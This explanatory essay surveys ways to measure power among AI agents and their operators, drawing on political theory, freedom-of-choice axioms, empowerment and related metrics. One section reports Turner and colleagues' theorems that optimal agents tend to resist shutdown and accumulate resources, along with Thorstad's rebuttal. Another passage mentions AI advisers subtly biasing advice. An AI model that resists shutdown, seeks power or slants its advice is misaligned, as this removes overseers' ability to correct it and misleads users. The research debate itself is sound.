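# Measuring how power and options are distributed among AI systems and their operators

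## What has to be decided before power can be measured

Measuring how power is distributed among AI systems means finding out how much each system, and each person or organisation behind one, can bring about, and how evenly that ability is spread among them. The methods draw on definitions of power from political theory, long-standing formulas for income inequality and market concentration from economics, and ways of scoring what an artificial agent can do to its surroundings from computer science.

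Suppose that three companies run most of the world's AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code editor. An observer who says that power is concentrating may mean the companies' chips, the skill of their models, what their agents are permitted to do, or the companies' hold over customers who cannot leave. These do not always change together. If one company doubles its stock of chips in the same month that a court bars its agents from making payments, its resources grow while its agents' options shrink.

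Much of the worry about AI concentrating power concerns labour. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts 130,000 at the peak of the Manhattan Project and 1.5 million at Amazon today. A group with a big enough AI workforce would no longer have to persuade people to do the work. Strikes would lose their force, and a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would benefit less from keeping its citizens healthy and content. The United Nations' advisory body on AI lists power concentration among the technology's risks, according to *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far language models help users who seek to shift power.

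In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025, and the panel ranked power centralisation among the five most severe. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of it causing a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. That figure averages personal judgements made on a scale that places deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions side by side, so it is better evidence of how worried the panel was than of how likely the harm is.

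Wide dispersion has dangers too. A sole developer would face no pressure from rivals to skimp on safety, as 80,000 Hours concedes, and fewer people could misuse AI to build a biological weapon if only one actor had systems able to help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise finds hazards in both narrow access and wide diffusion. Concentration can also both help and harm users. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026), the same corporate control that can make advanced tools widely available can also create dependence that is hard to escape. Inferring danger from a measure of concentration therefore requires a further judgement about what the actors would do with their power.

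### The four decisions

Four decisions stand behind any number for the distribution of power:

1. The quantity. It may be resources, capabilities, options or influence over others.
2. The score. Some rule has to turn what each actor has of that quantity into a number.
3. The actors. Someone has to say who or what counts as one holder of power.
4. The index. A formula then summarises all the scores in a single figure.

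Economists who study income face nearly the same list. *Inequality* (Cowell 2006) begins with a quantity called income, which in practice may be wealth or spending, then a set of receivers, who may be persons or households, and then an index. Scoring is needed when households differ in size. A family of four has a lower standard of living on $60,000 a year than a single person does, so economists divide household income by a number of "equivalent adults" before they compare households. How to set that number is a separate question. Because power has no unit like the dollar, the choice of quantity and score matters far more for power than for income.

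People who publish figures on AI usually settle all four points without discussing them. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. In both cases the quantity is a resource or sales of one, the actors are companies, and the summary is a share of the total. Choosing different actors can greatly change the result. According to figures in 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, so the same economy looks far more concentrated when measured by country than by company.

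An actor is whatever the measurer counts as one holder of power: a running AI agent, a model, a company, a state or a person. An operator is the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and can direct it. If one operator runs 10,000 copies of an agent, the measurer may count them as 10,000 small holders of power or as one large one. Writers on AI disagree about whether AI systems should count as actors. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They classify these systems by function, without suggesting that the systems are persons. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, who propose a composite measure in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, start instead from four human groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government.

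The last decision is which index to use, and it matters because different indices measure different things. An inequality index measures how unevenly a quantity is spread over a given population, while a concentration index measures how far the total lies in few hands. If two companies each hold half of a market, an inequality index shows no inequality between them, but a concentration index is high because only two companies hold the whole market.

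### Power to and power over

Choosing a quantity to measure requires some idea of what power is, and political theorists use two conceptions. "Power to" is the ability to reach outcomes. Thomas Hobbes described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word shares its root with the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, to be able. "Power over" is the ability to change what other actors do or get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the long dispute between the two conceptions.

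An option set makes "power to" countable. It contains the outcomes an actor can bring about by its own choice, given its situation. An AI travel agent with a payment card and permission to use it can book the flight, book the train or book nothing, so its option set has three members. If the operator withdraws the card, only booking nothing is left, even though the model is as capable as before. Because the set contains outcomes rather than actions, ten ways of buying the same train ticket count as one option if only the ticket matters. An outcome that needs someone else's consent belongs in the set only if the agent can secure that consent.

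The classic definitions concern power over others. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. He distinguished power from authority, where people obey a command because it is a command. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if it can expect them to obey its orders whatever the orders contain. By that test, an operator has authority over its AI agents, while a cloud company that dictates prices to its customers has only power over them.

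In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl also proposed a number for it:

amount of power = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Suppose the US Senate would vote for a tax rise with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for one on television, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The president's power over that vote, by that means, is the difference, 0.3. A parent has a kind of negative power if asking a son to mow the lawn reliably sends him off swimming when he would otherwise have stayed at home.

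The formula works for one respondent and one response, but it doesn't show how to combine several into a total. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near the office from overstaying the legal limit. Comparing their power overall would mean combining what each could make people do, how many people each could affect and how far each shifted the odds, and Dahl saw no valid way to put the three on one scale. Anyone who gives a company a single score for its influence over customers, rivals and governments has the same problem and has to choose weights to solve it.

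Cause and effect are also easy to get backwards. In another of Dahl's examples, the president of a corporation announces policies and every top official complies at once. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had suggested each policy beforehand. An operator who approves whatever plan an AI agent drafts may be in the president's position. Anyone who measured influence by who gave the final order would then credit the operator with influence that partly belongs to the agent.

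Theorists still disagree on whether "power over", the capacity to impose one's will on others, is one kind of "power to". Amy Allen and Steven Lukes hold that it is, while Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg treat the two as separate concepts. If Allen and Lukes are right, "B changes course" can go into A's option set like any other outcome, and one list may cover both. Otherwise, each actor needs two scores. There is a practical reason to keep separate scores in either case, because every agent in a group can gain options at the same time, but when one of them gains the ability to overrule the rest on a shared decision, the rest lose control of it.

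Both kinds of power are capacities that an actor can hold without using, so counting visible victories is a poor way to measure them. Dahl and colleagues studied who prevailed on key issues in New Haven city politics. They found that different groups won on different issues and concluded that no single elite ruled. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that the powerful can also keep a grievance off the agenda. Lukes added that the powerful can shape what people want, so that no grievance forms.

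An AI adviser can influence a choice by leaving options out or by favouring one of them. Suppose a business asks an adviser to help it choose among ten suppliers. If the adviser lists only three, the other seven are left out of consideration, though the business could still find them. Alternatively, the adviser might list all ten but always slightly favour a partner of the company that built it. 80,000 Hours includes such subtly biased advice among the ways AI could help concentrate power. The business still has ten options, so counting them would not show that its choice had shifted. Without an open conflict, it is also hard to tell influence from honest agreement.

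Iris Marion Young's view of power challenges any attempt to measure its distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that power is a relation that exists in action, not a stuff that people hold in larger or smaller amounts, and that domination can persist in a society where power is widely dispersed. Her objection is strong against a tally of computer chips or money. It applies less to a count of options, because one actor can gain an option without another losing one, which could not happen with a fixed stock. But a list with one score per actor still leaves out who depends on whom. Two markets can have identical scores even if, in one of them, every small company rents its computing from the largest.

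### Where resources, capability and influence come apart

Resources are the easiest of the four quantities to observe, so people tend to measure them in place of the other three. Dahl called an actor's resources the base of its power, which he described as "inert, passive" until the actor exploits it. For example, a company with a warehouse full of AI chips and no electricity to run them has plenty of resources but can do very little with them.

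Capability is what a system can do on specified tasks, and it can differ from the system's options. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that connecting a model to an outside service lets it carry out an operation that it could otherwise only describe, with no change to the model itself. If one copy of a model were confined to a chat window and another held the password to a company's servers, the two would score the same on a test but have very different option sets.

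A system can have more or less influence than its capability suggests. A fairly simple system that screens every loan application at a large bank affects more lives than a highly capable one that nobody consults, and a model with no tools may have great influence if people act on what it writes. An agent can also have many options but little influence. For example, it may be able to arrange the files in its own workspace in thousands of ways without affecting anyone else.

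### Four agents

An example with four AI agents shows how each later choice changes the result. The agents can reliably reach 2, 4, 16 and 1,024 outcomes, respectively. "Reliably" means that an agent can bring the outcome about nearly every time it tries, so an outcome that depends on guessing a password by luck doesn't count. The first agent might approve or refuse a refund, and the second might send a customer's complaint to any of four departments. The third could control four independent on-off switches, which have 16 possible settings, and the fourth could control ten, which have 1,024.

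The gap between the largest and smallest agents depends on whether we count outcomes or choices. The largest has 512 times as many outcomes as the smallest, but it makes ten yes-or-no choices to the smallest agent's one, so by that count the gap is only ten to one. Both figures are correct, but neither accounts for what the outcomes are worth. If the ten switches only turn decorations on a web page on and off, the smallest agent, which decides on refunds, may matter more to everyone concerned.

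The four numbers don't include who operates the agents. If one company operates all four, counting operators gives a single holder of power. The numbers also don't include whether the agents can interfere with one another. If one of the ten switches shuts down the refund system, the largest agent has power over the smallest as well as more options. Finally, if a hundred new agents joined the group, each with two outcomes, the original four would lose nothing, and a reader has to decide whether a measure of concentration should change.

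## Counting the options in a set

Ranking the four agents by their 2, 4, 16 and 1,024 outcomes applies the cardinality rule, which ranks option sets by the number of options they contain. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions must also accept this rule, even though it looks crude. They asked how much freedom of choice a set of options gives a person, but their theorem applies equally to "power to", because in both cases the set contains what an actor can have by choosing it. Most of the objections to the rule also apply to "power to".

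### Three axioms and a proof

Start with a finite list of possible options, and compare sets of options from that list. A ~ B means that two sets offer equal freedom, and A ≻ B means that A offers more. The comparisons have to be transitive: if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Pattanaik and Xu add three axioms:

1. No choice. All sets with a single option offer equal freedom, so {x} ~ {y}.
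2. Some choice. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Independence. Adding the same new option to two sets keeps their order, and so does taking it away again.

Only the cardinality rule satisfies all of them. The proof first shows that sets of equal size tie. By No choice, {train} ~ {bus}. Independence lets us add a plane to both sides, which gives {train, plane} ~ {bus, plane}, so swapping the train for the bus doesn't change the set's ranking. The same reasoning covers any swap in a set of any size, because the shared options can be added one at a time. A second swap turns {bus, plane} into {bus, ferry}, and enough swaps turn any set into any other set of the same size, so they all tie.

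It remains to show that larger sets offer more freedom. By Some choice, {train, bus} ≻ {train}. Adding a plane to both sides gives {train, bus, plane} ≻ {train, plane}, so an extra option increases freedom in larger sets too. For example, any three options from a set of five tie with a set of three, and adding back the other two one at a time increases freedom at each step. The set of five therefore offers more freedom than the set of three.

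Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find which matters most. If the Some choice axiom requires only that adding a second option never reduces freedom, just one other ranking satisfies the axioms, and it ranks all sets as equal. If Independence is also weakened so that an added option can turn a strict ranking into a tie, rankings that count options only up to a cap satisfy them too. With a cap of 16, for example, the agent with 16 outcomes ties with the agent with 1,024. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, so Foster concludes that No choice is the key axiom.

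The theorem only ranks sets of options by how much freedom they give. It ranks a set of 1,024 outcomes above a set of 16, but this doesn't mean the larger set gives 64 times as much freedom. The theorem also assumes that an actor gets whichever option it picks, with no risk of failure and no interference from others.

### Duplicates, worthless options and redescription

Suppose a traveller can take only a red train, and the railway adds a blue one that leaves from the same platform and arrives at the same time. By Some choice, the traveller is now freer. More oddly, Independence implies that the two trains offer as much freedom as the blue train and a plane, because {red train} ties with {plane} and adding the blue train to both must preserve the tie. In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) similarly object that a count ranks ten ways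 of walking to work above one way of walking and one of cycling.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to No choice. In his example, one person may walk home but may not hop there on one leg, while another may hop but not walk. Each has one option, so they are equally free under No choice. Sen thought this absurd because both would rather walk. His example also counts against Some choice, because also letting the walker hop gives them nothing worth having. Foster adds that when preferences are known, defenders of No choice have to explain why a measure of freedom should ignore those preferences.

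The count also depends on how finely the measurer describes the outcomes. All three axioms can hold under each description while the ranking changes between descriptions, so no single axiom is at fault. If the refund agent also sets the amount, from $1 to $50 in whole dollars, it has 51 outcomes, counting refusal. If all that matters for the two agents with switches is how many switches are on, the agent with four switches has 5 outcomes and the agent with ten has 11.

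| Agent | Outcomes as first described | Outcomes as redescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 2 | 51 |
| Complaints | 4 | 4 |
| Four switches | 16 | 5 |
| Ten switches | 1,024 | 11 |

The refund agent moves from last place to first, although no agent's abilities have changed. Counting fails when outcomes vary continuously. A thermostat that can take any setting between 18 and 19 degrees has infinitely many outcomes, and so does one that runs from 5 to 30. Pattanaik and Xu later studied rankings for such cases, including ranking sets by their length or volume.

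One way to decide how to describe the options is to ask which differences could matter to the chooser. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, group outcomes together if a person would be indifferent between them under every preference that person might have. For example, three employees can divide three offices among themselves in six ways, but for an employee who cares only about their own office, these form three groups.

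This works less well for power, because a difference that doesn't matter to the chooser may matter a lot to someone else. For example, a bank may not care which of two applicants its agent turns down, but the choice matters to the applicants. Basteck and Lojkine therefore define a separate set of outcomes that matter to other people, and treat influence over those outcomes as power over others.

### Ranking by what the chooser might want

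The most direct answer to Sen is to rank sets by their best option, which economists call the indirect-utility rule. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) gives the condition from which David Kreps derived the rule in 1979: if A is at least as good as B, then adding everything in B to A does not improve A. Under this rule, adding hopping to walking or a blue train to a red one improves nothing.

The drawback of this rule is that only the best option counts. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who picks civil engineering from a wide range of careers. The rule ranks her set of careers no higher than one that contains only civil engineering. Likewise, an agent with 1,024 outcomes would tie with an agent with two if their best outcomes were equally good.

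Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu tried to combine the quality of options with their quantity. One of their rules compares the best options first and uses the count only to break ties, while another does the reverse. If x is better than y and y is better than z, the quality-first rule ranks {x} above {y, z} and the count-first rule ranks it below. A more cautious rule ranks two sets only where quality and quantity agree, so it does not rank this pair.

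Kreps also offered a reason to value options that a person may never take, which is that people don't always know what they will want. He modelled someone who picks a set today and an option from it later, once their tastes are clear. If each possible taste t has probability p(t), and u(x, t) is the worth of option x to a person with that taste, the value of the set A is:

V(A) = sum over all tastes t of p(t) × (the highest u(x, t) among the options x in A)

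Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want speed or calm tomorrow. If they want speed, the plane is worth 10 and the train 4. If they want calm, the train is worth 10 and the plane 4. A ticket for either one alone is worth 7 on average, and a ticket valid for both is worth 10, because the traveller can choose whichever suits the day. Adding a second, equally good train or a worthless option leaves the total at 10. The formula therefore gives no extra value to duplicates or worthless options, but it needs a list of tastes, a probability for each, and values that are comparable from one taste to another. It also gives flexibility no value when people are certain what they will want. A traveller who is certain to want calm gains nothing from adding the plane to a train ticket.

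Foster points out that counting can reappear as a special case of this approach. If every possible ordering of the options is equally likely, no option is more promising than another, so the sets differ only in how many options they contain. For instance, if the worth of each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of k options is worth k/(k + 1) on average. The four agents then score about 0.67, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.999, the same order that counting gives. But the agent with 1,024 outcomes is now barely ahead of the one with 16, because each additional option raises the average by less than the one before.

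Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, writing in 1982, looked instead to the preferences that reasonable people might have in the chooser's position. They called an option significant if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. It seems natural to require that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. Jones and Sugden proved that these two principles clash with No choice whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another:

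- Walking is significant beside hopping, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}.
- Hopping is insignificant beside walking, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}.
- By No choice, {walk} ~ {hop}, which contradicts the other two.

In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu characterised a rule that counts only the options that some reasonable person would rank best in the set, including joint best. The rule still satisfies No choice, and hopping no longer adds to the count when walking is available. However, a red and a blue train still count as two if any reasonable person ranks them joint best. An excellent new option can also lower the score. Suppose people can walk or cycle to work, and some would reasonably prefer each. If their city offers them a free taxi that every reasonable person likes better, their count falls from two to one. The rule also requires someone to decide which preferences are reasonable.

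### Weighting options by their variety

Other repairs try to measure how different the options are. The crudest only classifies each pair of options as similar or dissimilar. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed sorting a set into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, then counting the groups, as Nehring and Puppe explain in *Diversity*. The two trains form one group and the plane another. This rule needs very little information, but it ignores degrees of similarity. If fares within $10 of each other count as similar, fares of $100, $110 and $120 need two groups, and so do fares of $100 and $10,000.

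Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert looked at the range a set of options covers. In the version Ryan describes, an option that lies between existing ones adds nothing to the range. A heater with settings of 18 and 24 degrees has as wide a range as one that also has every setting in between, which is why Klemisch-Ahlert's rules combine range with a count of the options.

Nehring and Puppe (2002) propose a more flexible method in *A Theory of Diversity*, which they wrote with species conservation in mind. They give each attribute a weight and add up the weights of all attributes that at least one member of the set has, counting each attribute once. For the set {red train, blue train, plane}, suppose that travelling by rail and travelling by air each have weight 10, while being the red train and being the blue train each have weight 1.

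| Set | Attributes present | Diversity | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| {red train} | rail, red | 11 | 1 |
| {red train, blue train} | rail, red, blue | 12 | 2 |
| {red train, plane} | rail, red, air | 21 | 2 |
| All three | rail, red, blue, air | 22 | 3 |

The blue train adds 1 to the red train's score, whereas the plane adds 10. If the colours had no weight, the blue train would add nothing. The method solves the problem of duplicates if someone can supply the weights. With n options there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for each group of options that might have something in common. That makes 7 for the three ways of travelling, 65,535 for the agent with 16 outcomes, and a number with more than 300 digits for the agent with 1,024 outcomes.

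The task is manageable if the options have some structure. If every relevant attribute of the switches has a form such as "switch 1 on and switch 3 off", then by Nehring and Puppe's formula four switches have 81 attributes and ten have 59,049. If each switch also contributes independently of the others, three weights per switch are enough, or 30 for the largest agent. Both simplifications are assumptions, and independence is a poor one if, for example, two switches are harmless separately but open a safe together.

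It would be easier to measure how far apart each pair of options is and build up from there. Nehring and Puppe show why that can fail, with an example that fits the agent with four switches. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and compare two sets of settings:

- {0000, 0011, 1010, 0110}
- {0000, 0011, 1010, 1001}

In both sets, every pair of settings differs in exactly two switches, so a measure based on pairs gives both sets the same score. But the upper set offers a choice about all four switches, while the second switch is off in every setting of the lower set. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several ways to build a freedom ranking from the distances between options, without using preferences, and found that each led to an impossibility result.

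Fayard and colleagues' measure of freedom combines the variety of options with their value. They score each option on several dimensions of welfare, such as health and mobility, and discard any option that another one beats or equals on every dimension. Then they take the region of scores at or below those of at least one remaining option and add up the value of every point in it. A weighting function sets how much the better points count relative to the worse ones. A duplicate option adds no freedom because it doesn't enlarge the region.

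In their worked example, each option is scored on two dimensions, and its value is the sum of the two scores. Set A contains only (10, 3). Set B contains eight options, from (1, 8) and (2, 7) to (8, 1). Set C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Weighting in Fayard and colleagues | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option only | 13 | 9 | 12 | A |
| Value squared | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A |
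| Value | 195 | 204 | 210 | C |
| Square root of value | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | B |

Each of the three sets comes first under some weighting, and a simple count would put B first. Fayard and colleagues intend the weighting to express how much a person values choice for its own sake, and they leave how to determine it to later work. Someone comparing companies or AI agents would have to choose both the dimensions and the weighting, and could reach any of three conclusions from the same options.

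### The case for counting anyway

Pattanaik and Xu were interested in the intrinsic value of freedom, the value of having a choice apart from what one gets by choosing. The philosopher Ian Carter likewise argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do, partly because nobody knows in advance which of those things will matter. On this view, a measure that weights each option by its worth measures how good a person's prospects are rather than how much freedom that person has.

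Measures based on the chooser's preferences can also miss obvious differences in power. Basteck and Lojkine mention that a slave with a benevolent master may enjoy high welfare but have no power. If the master always provides what the slave would have chosen, the indirect-utility rule ranks the slave's single option as equal to a free person's many options.

The argument for counting options that look pointless is stronger for power than for freedom, because an option that is worthless to its holder may still threaten others. No reasonable person would choose to delete a hospital's patient records, so a count of reasonable options excludes deletion. But an agent that can delete the records has more power than one that can't, and the hospital would want a measure of power to reflect that difference. Anyone who is unsure what an AI system would choose, or who might later direct it, has good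 reason to count these options.

That responds to Sen's objection but does not address duplicates and redescription, which are problems even if all options matter equally. Carter instead measures the physical extent, in space and time, of what a person can do, so describing one action in ten ways adds nothing. But physical extent can be a poor guide to importance. An agent that changes one digit in a bank's ledger disturbs far less of the world than one that moves a crate across a warehouse.

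Foster gives counting a more modest role, as the natural rule for a measurer who has no information to distinguish the options. Pattanaik and Xu came to regard the plain count as too naive, and their later rules consider how similar the options are and which preferences over them are reasonable. For AI agents, the measurer usually knows at least which outcomes are near-copies and which ones other people would notice, and can merge the near-copies before counting.

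## Measuring what an agent can bring about

Agents sometimes fail at what they choose to do, and they often need many steps to reach an outcome. A count of options leaves this out, so computer scientists instead score an agent's position within a model of the world. The model lists the possible states of the world and the chance that each action leads from one state to another. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens later. POWER is the best result the agent could get, averaged over many possible goals. A newer measure adds up the agent's chances of attaining each goal, and accounts for poor choices as well as bad luck.

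### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry about what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain its appeal with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations.

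Let A be the action and S the later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows the action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Then:

empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S|A), over all ways of mixing the available actions

Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what the agent could do and not on what it usually does.

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result, so H(S|A) is zero. H(S) is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment equals log₂ of the number of reachable states. The four agents with 2, 4, 16 and 1,024 outcomes have 1, 2, 4 and 10 bits. Empowerment therefore ranks them in the same order as the cardinality rule, but the gaps are smaller because bits count yes-or-no choices.

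Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a switch does the opposite of what the agent wants one time in ten. The agent can still reach both positions, but 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after it acts, which leaves 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the switch goes wrong half the time, the agent's action doesn't affect the result and empowerment is zero.

The measurer also has to choose a horizon, the number of steps the agent may take. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, the agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. On an open floor it can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment rises from 2.3 to 3.7 to 5.9 bits. Walls lower both the number of squares it can reach and its empowerment.

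Changing the time horizon can reverse how two agents rank. Suppose the agent with four switches can set them all at once, while the agent with ten can flip at most one per step. After one step, the four-switch agent can reach 16 settings and the ten-switch agent only 11. After two steps the ten-switch agent can reach 56, and after ten it can reach all 1,024.

An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. For example, a lever might open a valve when pushed up and close it when pulled down on half of all days, and do the reverse on the other half. An agent that knows which kind of day it is has 1 bit of empowerment, while one that doesn't know has none, because neither movement makes the valve more likely to be open. Salge and colleagues report more generally that knowing more about the state of the world can raise an agent's average empowerment but never lower it.

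The original definition counts only effects that the agent can sense. This settles which outcomes are distinct, since two that the agent can't tell apart count as one. But it is a poor way to measure power, because it would ignore an agent's ability to delete a hospital's records if the agent could never detect the result. A measure meant to capture that danger should count effects on the world instead of on the agent's sensors.

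### POWER

Empowerment gives a useless state as much weight as a valuable one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent can get from state s if it acts perfectly. The definition is:

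POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total reward into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent picks one of k final outcomes and stays there, and each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent picks the outcome with the highest reward, M, and receives M at every later step. With discounting, those rewards add up to γM/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives M. The chance that all k rewards fall below x is xᵏ, so the average value of M is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). Kreps's formula for uncertain tastes gave the same result on the same assumptions.

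POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay where it wants to be. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move between two states and remain in either has 2/3. If an agent can remain in its current state but must return immediately after visiting the other, its POWER is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1. The last two agents can each reach two states, so counting reachable states would give them equal scores.

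Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have more POWER for most distributions of goals, in a special sense of "most". For example, one path at a fork might lead to a single final outcome and the other to a choice of two. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is on the path with two. The theorem generalises this to any distribution of goals. If some states can be relabelled so that everything the agent could usefully do from state A matches something it could do from state B, then at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour B, the state with more options, as favour A.

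So if a perfect agent maximises its long-run average reward, most goals, in this sense, give it a reason to avoid being shut down, because shutdown leaves it in one state for good. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### The dispute over what the theorems imply

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the claim that many AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad does not challenge the theorems, and finds it unsurprising that agents would seek a better position from which to achieve their goals.

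One objection is that the theorems suggest an agent with dangerous goals would resist shutdown, but not that agents will have dangerous goals in the first place. An agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales, also benefits from more POWER.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If each state involves a different way of counting sheep, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering Dreamland. If Dreamland has 99 states with independent rewards, and the agent can stay in any of them, its POWER is 0.99, compared with 0.5 for ordinary shutdown. A defender could reply that no sensible agent would value the 99 states differently. If they all have the same reward, Dreamland's POWER falls back to 0.5, but then the number of states no longer determines what agents will do. Measuring POWER therefore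 runs into the redescription problem here too.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about which goals an agent will have by counting reassigned goals. There are many ways to harm an old woman crossing the road and only a few ways to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Similarly, even if most reassigned goals would lead an agent to resist shutdown, an agent that has learned to accept it need not have done so by luck.

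Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this point, writing that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, though they thought bad incentives might still be hard to avoid. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results from perfect agents to a wide range of decision procedures. It also shows that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake. These results help answer the complaint that no real agent is perfect, but they don't answer Thorstad's last objection, because training need not make every setting equally likely.

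The dispute is about how agents will behave, so it is a weaker objection to POWER as a measure of ability, since an agent can have high POWER and no inclination to use it.

### Unreliable options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, wanted a measure of people's power that an AI system could aim to protect. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the chance that they would attain it if they wanted it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is:

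power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of C(g) to the power ζ

The number ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Under these axioms, a goal that the person can't attain adds nothing to their power. Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so ζ must exceed 1. Delaying every goal equally leaves rankings unchanged. If a person faces two unrelated situations at once, their total power is the sum of their power in each, which requires the logarithm.

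*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version, compares a choice between two guaranteed outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the guaranteed outcomes give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The coin tosses have four possible results, and the person can get any one of them with probability 1/2, which gives log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits.

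The three measures treat unreliable options quite differently. The table assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, that its goals concern only the final outcome, and, for POWER, that rewards are independent and uniformly distributed.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Heitzig and Potham, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two certain outcomes | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Same choice, but the wrong outcome occurs one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
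| Choice of two coin tosses with four different results | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| One of four outcomes at random, whatever the agent does | 0 | 0.50 | −2 |

Empowerment is the same for the two coin tosses as for the two certain outcomes, because in both cases the action settles one yes-or-no question about the result. It is lower for the switch that works nine times in ten. The other two measures rank the switch above the coin tosses, which seems right if power means getting what one wants.

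The score of −2 helps explain why Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. A person who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits, and a person whose outcome is fixed has 0. If chance alone decides, the score is −2, which treats chance as having as much power as the person had in the first case. This convention isn't evidence about how much reliability matters to people. The 2026 version also requires at least one possible goal to hold in every state, which keeps a full score from falling below zero.

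### Too many options to choose from

People also make mistakes when they choose. Heitzig and Potham model this with a number β, which is 0 for someone who picks at random and rises as choices improve. With k options, the chance of picking the one that the person wants is e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Adding an option creates one more goal that the person could attain, but it also makes every other goal a little harder to attain. Power is highest when the two effects balance:

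best number of options ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this comes to about 19 options, at which point the person gets what they want 53% of the time. An AI system that maximised people's empowerment would offer them as many options as possible, whereas one that used Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at around 19.

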